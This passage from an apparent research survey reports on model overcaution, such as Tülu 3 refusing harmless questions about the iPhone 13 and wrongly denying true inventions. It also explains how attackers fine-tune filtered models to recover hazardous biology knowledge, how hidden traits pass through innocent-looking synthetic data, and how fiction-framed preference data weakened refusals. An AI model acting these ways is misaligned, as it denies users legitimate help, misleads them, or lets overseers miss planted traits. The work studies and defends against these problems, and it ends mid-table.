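An attacker needed about 20 times as many tokens against DETER as against document filtering, but even that total, 2.09 million, is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. Both totals are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack, probably because the criteria for success differ. Here the attacker trains the model on medical papers, and success is measured by its loss on other medical papers. All the models had been trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how papers are written, with little gain in medical knowledge.

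The answers to medical questions support this reading. On these questions, DETER had lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longer attacks on the two largest models. Its advantage over document filtering remained, so suppression seems to add something, but much less than the factor of 20 suggests.

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that each came with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no defence worked when the model was fine-tuned and also given the passage. The researchers point out that a person who has found the passage could read it without a model, but this is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for many passages and combine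 them.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

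*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where filtering was ineffective. It is better evidence about the effect of halving the amount of data about a subject. A model trained on trillions of tokens may learn the subject well from half the usual amount, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters.

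Other developers disclose less or filter for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing personal data and sexual content, and defers filters for individual harms until future models. Stella Biderman, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could filter thoroughly but "don't really tell you anything". Outsiders can't judge whether a company's filter worked unless they know what share of the data was removed and how the model compares with an unfiltered one.

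### Useful knowledge, related texts and practical skill

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who may need exactly what the filter removed. One option is to keep two versions of the model and give trusted users the full one. Roland and colleagues get both versions from one training run by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on the subject always updates its module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. Deleting the module leaves a model much like one trained without that text. When only some of the sensitive text was labelled, this method removed the capability far better than filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which also confines a subject to particular parameters, reports better removal than filtering when labels contain errors.

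*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge and training the model to use it only after a special marker, which the company's servers insert. This could suit a company that runs its own model, but it offers little protection for released weights, because whoever runs the model can insert the marker.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, raises the political objection that the same filters can remove historical events or viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset could also affect the models other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Publishing the filtering rules would help outsiders notice this, though a full list of hazardous terms could help an attacker.

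A model might also infer withheld material from related data that the filter allows. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins only, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead.

The tests mostly measure recall. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, but someone attempting real laboratory work also needs to plan it and find out why a step failed. Wallace and colleagues came closer to measuring usable skill. They trained gpt-oss as a well-funded attacker might, with a web browser and specialist data, and tested it on finding faults in laboratory procedures. It still did worse than human experts. Nobody has published such a test comparing two large models that differ only in whether their developer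 filtered the data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from few documents, while a model can be rude without any special knowledge. Computer security is a harder case because attackers need much of the same knowledge about software flaws that defenders need to fix them.

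## Estimating how much a training example contributed

Data attribution means looking for the training examples that caused something a model did. For example, a developer might want to know which pages led a model to get discount problems wrong. Most experiments described so far work in the opposite direction, measuring what a given dataset does to a model.

The usual definition of a cause here is counterfactual: how would the behaviour differ if the example had been absent? Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular wrong answer. Then, for a training example z:

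effect of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that asking how much a training example contributed involves three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to do to the example, and how training then proceeds. They tested this on an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects accurately. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for an answer. Two attribution methods can therefore give different results and both be correct.

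### Why nobody retrains for every example

Retraining the model without an example gives the ground truth for how much that example contributed, because it shows how the model would have turned out without it. But this takes one training run per example, so testing every document in Olmo 3's midtraining mix would take 236 million midtraining runs.

Variation between random seeds also usually hides the effect of one document. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this by fixing the seed and the order of the data, so that only the example changes. The result then applies to one training run, and a different document might matter more in another.

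Datamodels need fewer training runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers build them by training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts each model's behaviour from the examples in its subset. Each example's coefficient estimates its effect on the behaviour. This still takes far too many runs for a large model, so most methods work from a model that has already been trained.

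### The influence function

The best-known of these methods comes from statistics. It estimates how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the behaviour.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises:

average loss(θ) + ε × loss(z, θ)

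Setting ε to −1/n removes z by cancelling its share of the average. The derivation uses gradients, which list how fast a quantity changes with each parameter.

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. The extra term adds ε × g_z, where g_z is the gradient of z's loss.
3. The parameters move by some amount Δθ until the total gradient is zero again. Near the minimum, this move changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction.
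4. So HΔθ + ε g_z = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z.
5. If g_f is the gradient of the behaviour, the behaviour changes by about g_f · Δθ. Putting in ε = −1/n gives the estimate:

change in f from removing z ≈ (1/n) × g_f · H⁻¹ g_z

The inverse Hessian is there because the same push moves parameters further where the loss is flat than where it is steeply curved.

We can check the formula on a model with one parameter, θ. The model learns the mean of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 by minimising the average of ½(z − θ)², and the behaviour is its prediction, θ. The minimum is at θ* = 8, where the gradient for each number is 8 − z. H and g_f are both 1, so the estimated change is (8 − z)/5.

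| Number removed | Estimated change | New mean | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.2 | 9.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +0.8 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | +0.4 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 20 | −2.4 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

The estimates rank the numbers correctly but are all 20% too small, because removing a number also removes a fifth of the curvature, which the formula doesn't account for. This error would be negligible with a million examples, but it grows when several examples are removed at once. The estimates for 8 and 20 add up to −2.4, but removing both lowers the mean by 4.

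### What changes in a large model

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid storing the full matrix. GradSim leaves the Hessian out and scores examples by how similar their gradients are to the gradient of the behaviour. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from the gradients. K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time, as a product of two much smaller matrices. In this comparison, all three methods also compress the gradients. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues first applied them to large language models in 2023, using a refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC.

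The derivation also assumes things that aren't true of language models. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient in step 1 isn't zero. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case H has no useful inverse. Researchers fix this by adding a constant to H's diagonal, but the formula then estimates a slightly different quantity.

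The formula also ignores the order of the training examples, though a document used in the last week of training may affect the final language model more than one used in the first. When training has several stages, there is no single average loss that the final parameters minimise. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because removing a task changes the attempts the model later learns from.

### How often influence functions find the right text

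Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data using a skill whose source they knew. They trained two models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one with the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern, such as matching "himself" to "the boy", and one without them. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence contained the pattern.

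The share that did was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for "himself" and "herself". It was at most 35% for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, found the right sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time.

Some of the apparent misses may be real causes. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could well help. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a related study by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

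In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents stating facts about made-up functions. This gave clearer results because the model could only have learned the answers from those documents. When one document stated each fact, TRAK, an approximation that compresses gradients with random projections, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% of those documents. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% between the same two conditions. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

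Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p. At p = 0.99, this factor makes the gradient a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, so the words that state a well-learned fact have little effect on the estimate. Averaging over a whole document, including its irrelevant words, weakens their effect further. The researchers removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

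They also removed the highest-ranked documents for a separate set of facts and retrained. With the original scores, accuracy fell by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. With the new loss, it fell by 40% for TRAK, and with both changes, it fell by 46% for EK-FAC. It is surprising that using a different loss from the one used in training helps so much. A likely reason is that these methods measure gradients at the end of training, when the model already knows the fact, but the document affected the model earlier, when p was low.

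### When credit does not divide

Even perfect retraining can give a misleading estimate of an example's contribution if other examples teach the same thing. Suppose two pages contain the same wrong rule for discounts, and either is enough to teach it. Removing one page changes nothing because the other remains, so each page scores zero, even though removing both would eliminate the error.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit differently. Documents are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each document's credit is the average change in the behaviour when it is added. With two duplicates, whichever is added first gets all the credit for that order, and each comes first in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally.

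| | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with one page | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour with both pages | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one page | 1 → 1, so 0 each | 1 → 0, so 1 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which makes them useful for dividing payments, while the effects of single removals add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying owners by Shapley value because single removals would give two owners of nearly identical work scores close to zero. Duplicates can still distort the result. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) derives that each of m interchangeable examples gets 1/m of the credit, so an owner who uploads nine copies of a page would get nine times as much as the owner of a single copy.

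Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means more than a million models for just 20 documents. Shapley values also don't identify which documents to delete. If either of two duplicates is enough to cause a behaviour, each gets half the credit, but deleting only one doesn't remove the behaviour. A developer who wants to change the behaviour should group near-duplicates and test the effect of removing the whole group.

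Exact duplicates are easy to group, but language models also learn from less obvious repetition. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested right. They then retrained it without the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without most sentences that mentioned only the rarer half. The retrained model got 261 of the original 660 wrong but still got about 400 right. It may have got some of those 400 right from general patterns, and the filter may have missed sentences that used other names for the same thing. The retrained model also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed, so some of the 261 losses were probably due to chance.

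### MAGIC: differentiating through the training run

MAGIC works back from the finished model through every training step, using the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the result. This method does not assume that training reached a minimum.

The one-parameter model shows why this accounts for the order of training examples. Suppose the model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it trains on. If it trains on 4 and then 8, it moves to 2 and then to 5. Changing the weight of 8 affects the result directly, but the second step halves the effect of changing the weight of 4. MAGIC estimates a change of −3 from removing 8 and −1 from removing 4, which is exactly right. If the model trains on 8 first, it moves to 4 and stays there when it trains on 4. The estimates are then −2 for removing 8 and 0 for removing 4.

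Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing many random subsets of the training data, retraining without each one, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the real one. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on instructions and removed 1% of the data at a time, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best alternative scored 0.25.

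*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results, though one of MAGIC's two creators also worked on this study. MAGIC scored 0.995 on a language model with 92 million parameters. On an image classifier, it scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. As with the mean of five numbers, the estimate gets less accurate as more data is removed.

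These scores provide little information about duplicates, because a test that removes a random 1% of the data will remove both copies of a page only about once in 10,000 tests. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning. A developer also has to use a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

The main obstacle is that each question takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself, which is feasible for a short fine-tune but not for frontier pretraining. For a single question about the small image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, but they can reuse most of that work for later questions. When Chen and colleagues tried to answer 500 questions with only 50 backward passes through training, the score on the language model fell from 0.995 to 0.39. With 100 passes, it was 0.55.

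### Methods based on similarity

Other methods look for training examples that resemble the behaviour, instead of simulating retraining. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) uses representation gradients. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for a token, and its gradient shows how those numbers would have to change to make the response more likely. For each example, the method joins the representation of the last token in the prompt to the gradient at the first token of the response. It then ranks the training examples by how closely they match the output being investigated.

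The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 ordinary ones. Of the 250 examples the method ranked highest, 98.8% were harmful, compared with 10% for a standard influence function. The method took 0.37 hours, while the influence function took about 20 hours.

The search results are impressive, but the planted examples were easy to recognise. In one test they were harmful requests, which look unlike ordinary instructions, in another they were all errors about silver, and in a third they all began with the same trigger. None of the competing methods was a plain text search, which might also have done well. The main experiments checked whether the method found planted examples, not whether it predicted the effect of removing them. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, showed that similarity between representations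 measures influence exactly only when training is a single step that adjusts the model's last layer, which is an artificial case.

OLMoTrace, a tool for Ai2's open models, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have copied the passage, but not that it would have written something else without it, because it may have learned the same thing from many paraphrases.

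| Method | What it measures | Cost | How well it predicts retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | The effect itself, plus noise unless the seed is fixed | One training run per example | It is the standard |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | An approximate effect of a small change in weight | Gradients for the whole training set, reusable for other questions | Rank correlations mostly below 0.4 in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests |
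| MAGIC | The exact effect of a small change in weight, in one run | Three to five training runs per question | Rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with 1% of the data removed |
| Representation gradients | Similarity inside the model | One backward pass per example | Tested on planted examples instead |
| OLMoTrace | Matching text | A text search | Makes no prediction |

A developer with a large model can use the methods that need little compute to list training examples that may have contributed, then remove them all and retrain to check, at least on a small scale. Poor estimates do less harm when developers use influence to select data, as in *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), because they then train on the selection and see whether it helped. Developers can also find such examples by searching the data for features they describe, such as flattery, but they need to check these by retraining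 too.

### Causes that leave no visible trace

All the text-based methods assume that the content of the responsible data is related to the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where it isn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment as follows.

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
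2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often outputs "cat", although no training example mentions an animal. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with an evil teacher, a reader could at least have noticed numbers such as 666 in the training data.

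Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises. If teacher and student started from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's on average, whatever the output is about. This helps explain why a shared starting point matters. The theorem doesn't directly cover the experiment above, where the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its instructions.

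The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at much higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

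The system prompt also affected how often the student mentioned wolves. With the model's standard system prompt in both training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. A developer could therefore miss an inherited trait by testing without the system prompt used in training.

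Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon an artefact of LoRA. That fits the small open models they studied, but Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works. More data may also strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of transfer rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Transfer weakened but didn't stop when the loss excluded the first token where teacher and student differed. This is compatible with Schrodi and colleagues' earlier result, because they eliminated the effect by masking every such token, not only the first.

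Scoring the number sequences one by one would probably help little here. The trait seems to come from slight biases spread across thousands of sequences, so removing any one sequence should change almost nothing. The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can pass on too, sometimes more strongly than the original. A developer who uses synthetic data should therefore record which model wrote it and with what instructions. If a student then behaves strangely, the developer can generate the same kind of data from a teacher without the suspected trait, train a second student on it, and check whether the behaviour recurs.

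## Tracing unwanted behaviours to their data: three investigations

Attribution methods start with a known behaviour and rank training examples by their estimated effect on it. A developer whose model behaves strangely usually starts with less information, perhaps a few odd answers and no idea which of a million examples matter. Three investigations published in 2026 traced odd behaviour to its likely source in the data or rewards. The strength of their evidence varies greatly, mainly because only some of the investigators retrained a model without the suspected cause.

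### A model that denied true inventions

Tülu 3 is an open assistant that Ai2 made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may reply that he did not invent it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this error to about 250 of the 940,000 examples in the model's supervised fine-tuning data. Those examples ask about inventions credited to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correct the mistake. They come from CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to teach models to challenge false assumptions.

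The answers in these examples are correct, but every example pairs a question of the form "When did X invent Y?" with a denial. A model can lower its loss on them by learning to answer any question of that form with a denial, regardless of the facts. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and an accidental feature of a chunk, such as its phrasing, can become the cue for the behaviour.

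The researchers built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such faults by searching for prompts that trigger a behaviour in the wrong context.

1. Write a rubric that describes the behaviour and when it is inappropriate. For the invention fault, the behaviour is telling users they are wrong when they are right.
2. Collect short descriptions of prompts, such as "asks about an inventor". The researchers took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts.
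3. Draw up to five descriptions at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Repeat this about 360 times.
4. Have the target model answer each prompt, and have a judge model score the answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Weight each description by the total score of the kept prompts that used it, then return to step 3 and draw by weight.

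Suppose two of the kept prompts are about inventors and scored 90 and 80, while one is about cooking and scored 75. The inventor description then has a weight of 170 and the cooking description 75, so the next round will draw the inventor description more than twice as often. A search typically runs for up to 20 rounds, and the researchers ran about 15 searches in parallel because each search tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

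SURF needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Among the 75 prompts it returned for each model, wrongful contradiction occurred in 85% for Tülu 3, 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23% for GPT-5.1. The search selected these prompts for failure, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem. When the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to every version, the failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent, so the failures were repeatable.

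Haiku 4.5 had an especially odd version of the fault. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In 20 trials of each wording, it always said no to "Is 2+5=7?" and never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't trace the cause.

### From the odd answer to the training questions

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches Tülu 3's public training data. Before any search, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions by meaning into 25,000 clusters.

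1. One judge model describes the faulty answer without seeing the rubric. A second judge picks the descriptions that best account for the failure, such as "denies that a named person made an invention".
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that came before those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs.
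4. Among the features of the failing prompt, it reports the one with the highest count. Here that might be "asks when a named person invented something".

The first judge doesn't see the rubric, because judges that see it tend to repeat it in descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions", which don't help with a search.

Tülu 3 also wrote unrequested code when a prompt used very formal language, and for this fault the count was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. A high count shows only a correlation. TURF doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature shared by most prompts would also score highly. Sometimes a keyword search was enough. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search for the name found several training examples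 containing refusals to give technical details of that phone.

### Removing the questions, or adding true ones

Murray and colleagues tested the invention fault by retraining. They varied the number of false-invention questions and, separately, the number of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Models denied fewer real inventions when trained with fewer false-invention questions or with more questions about real ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so both fixes preserved the skill the false-invention questions were meant to teach.

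Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also lowered the rate of wrongful denials, because the larger dataset had made the model more likely to contradict people in general. Removing only the 250 questions would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, but the finished Tülu 3 also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. In the checkpoints that Ai2 released, habits of this kind generally persisted through the later stages, though they sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in ways the researchers could not predict. It is fairly certain that the questions contributed to the fault, but much less certain how much of the fault in the finished model they caused.

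The investigation also led to a better evaluation, which asks about true and false inventions in the same words. A model that denies everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only false inventions. Developers should run the paired evaluation with the system prompt that users will get, because adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures that SURF could find in Claude models.

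### When the style of a question changes the score

The same kind of accidental cue can distort a capability benchmark. Tülu 3's training data includes tasks in which the model must extract information from a text. These tasks have a distinctive layout, with headings such as "Context:", and require answers of a word or two. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, into the same layout but did not ask for short answers.

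Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different training data, changed little in length or accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder. The comparison is weaker evidence than the invention experiment because the researchers didn't retrain Tülu 3 without the extraction tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways.

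As in the BBH case, a developer who saw only the lower score might order more reasoning data. Testing the model on a few hundred restyled questions first would show whether it can reason but has learned not to when questions have a certain style.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed, because both words were still rare.

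The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where it occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

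The prompt's request for playful language explains some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

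Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself earned the reward by replacing only the creature with something duller and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

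### How the habit spread, and why GPT-5.5 kept it

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative amount with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubles from 10% to 20%, the rate without it might double from 0.1% to 0.2%. Most mentions would still come from responses with the prompt, but the habit would have spread to responses without it.

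Reusing the model's outputs could then make the habit permanent. Playful answers earn a high reward and some of them mention goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often. When developers put some of these outputs into the supervised fine-tuning data, the next model learns the habit from those examples, even if developers have dropped the original reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

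OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex that the model must not mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

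OpenAI's explanation fits everything it observed, but the company changed several things at once and published no comparison of models trained with and without the reward. The fall in goblin mentions after it retired Nerdy doesn't confirm the explanation, because removing the prompt that asks for whimsy would reduce them whatever had happened in training. It is also unclear how much of the spread came from the reinforcement learning itself and how much from the reused outputs.

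An independent experiment makes the first route more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They repeated this with three other behaviours, training 120 models in all across 15 system prompts and two base models. Some behaviours remained limited to the prompt used in training, while those learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

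The researchers measured how narrow a habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Habits tended to be narrower when the training prompt moved the model further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. If Nerdy was close to ChatGPT's ordinary character, its goblin habit could have spread without any reused data. However, Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train their goblin habit, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure how close Nerdy was to ChatGPT's ordinary character.

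None of OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught the mentions of goblins, but the investigation produced several measures that could. A developer can count unusual words in each new model's answers, split the counts by personality, and track them during training with and without the prompt that a reward is meant for. The frog example shows why it helps to read some of the matches before filtering any data.

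### Predicting what preference data will teach

OpenAI had to work backwards from a model already in use. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict unwanted behaviours from the data before training. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because its product Silico will include the method. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, its own summary of the research, the company invites readers to sign up for Silico.

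The data was the preference part of Dolci, the post-training collection for Olmo 3. This part has about 260,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers trained on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

Their prediction uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing or using a table. The main version of the method works as follows.

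1. Run the model on both answers to every prompt and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together.
3. Group the pairs of answers by the concepts they contain, ignoring which answer was the chosen one.
4. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features is active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.
5. Subtract the same measure for all the other pairs, and keep only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

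Suppose 1,000 pairs concern dangerous requests inside a story. A feature for refusing is active only in the chosen answer in 100 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 600. The score is (100 − 600)/1,000 = −0.5. If the score for the rest of the data is −0.02, subtracting it gives −0.48, so training should make refusals rarer for requests like these. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer on average, which would make almost any feature look more common in them.

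The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. Its groups often contain about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs), close to the number of invention questions that misled Tülu 3.

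An R² of 0.9 is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the method finds 90% of faults. DPO trains a model to favour the chosen answers, and the test used prompts from the same dataset and measured the change with the same features as the prediction. Common changes, such as more formatting, could account for much of the fit. The lower figure is probably the better guide to rare faults, which developers are most likely to miss.

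### Lost refusals and other surprises in the data

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals. Standard tests confirmed that models complied with more harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire traced much of the increase to prompts that use fiction as an excuse. One describes a world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI, and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected answer refuses. After training on such pairs, the model also helped with a supposed thriller about an illegally modified gun, which it had previously refused.

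Bhalla and colleagues retrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with several repairs. They filtered out the suspect data in some runs, and in others they changed the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted concept)

Here λ sets how strongly to discourage the concept, and reversing the sign encourages it instead. Changing the reward was the only repair that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. This repair is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than filtering, because a reward that encourages refusals would increase them even if the fictional prompts had done no harm.

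To test the repairs on a behaviour with a known cause, the researchers added mentions of goblins to the training data. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to include goblins, and for 5% of the preference prompts they added pairs in which the chosen answer mentioned them. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four repairs reduced this sharply. One filtered out the goblin words. Another added an instruction during training that asked for goblins, a method others had tried against emergent misalignment.

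The experiment is better evidence that Goodfire's method can fix a fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The researchers already knew what they had planted and built their goblin detector from examples of it. In a stricter test, one team would plant several habits and another would look for them without being told what they were.

The method also turned up four narrower faults, and the researchers wrote a test for each.

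| Fault after preference training | New test | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|---|
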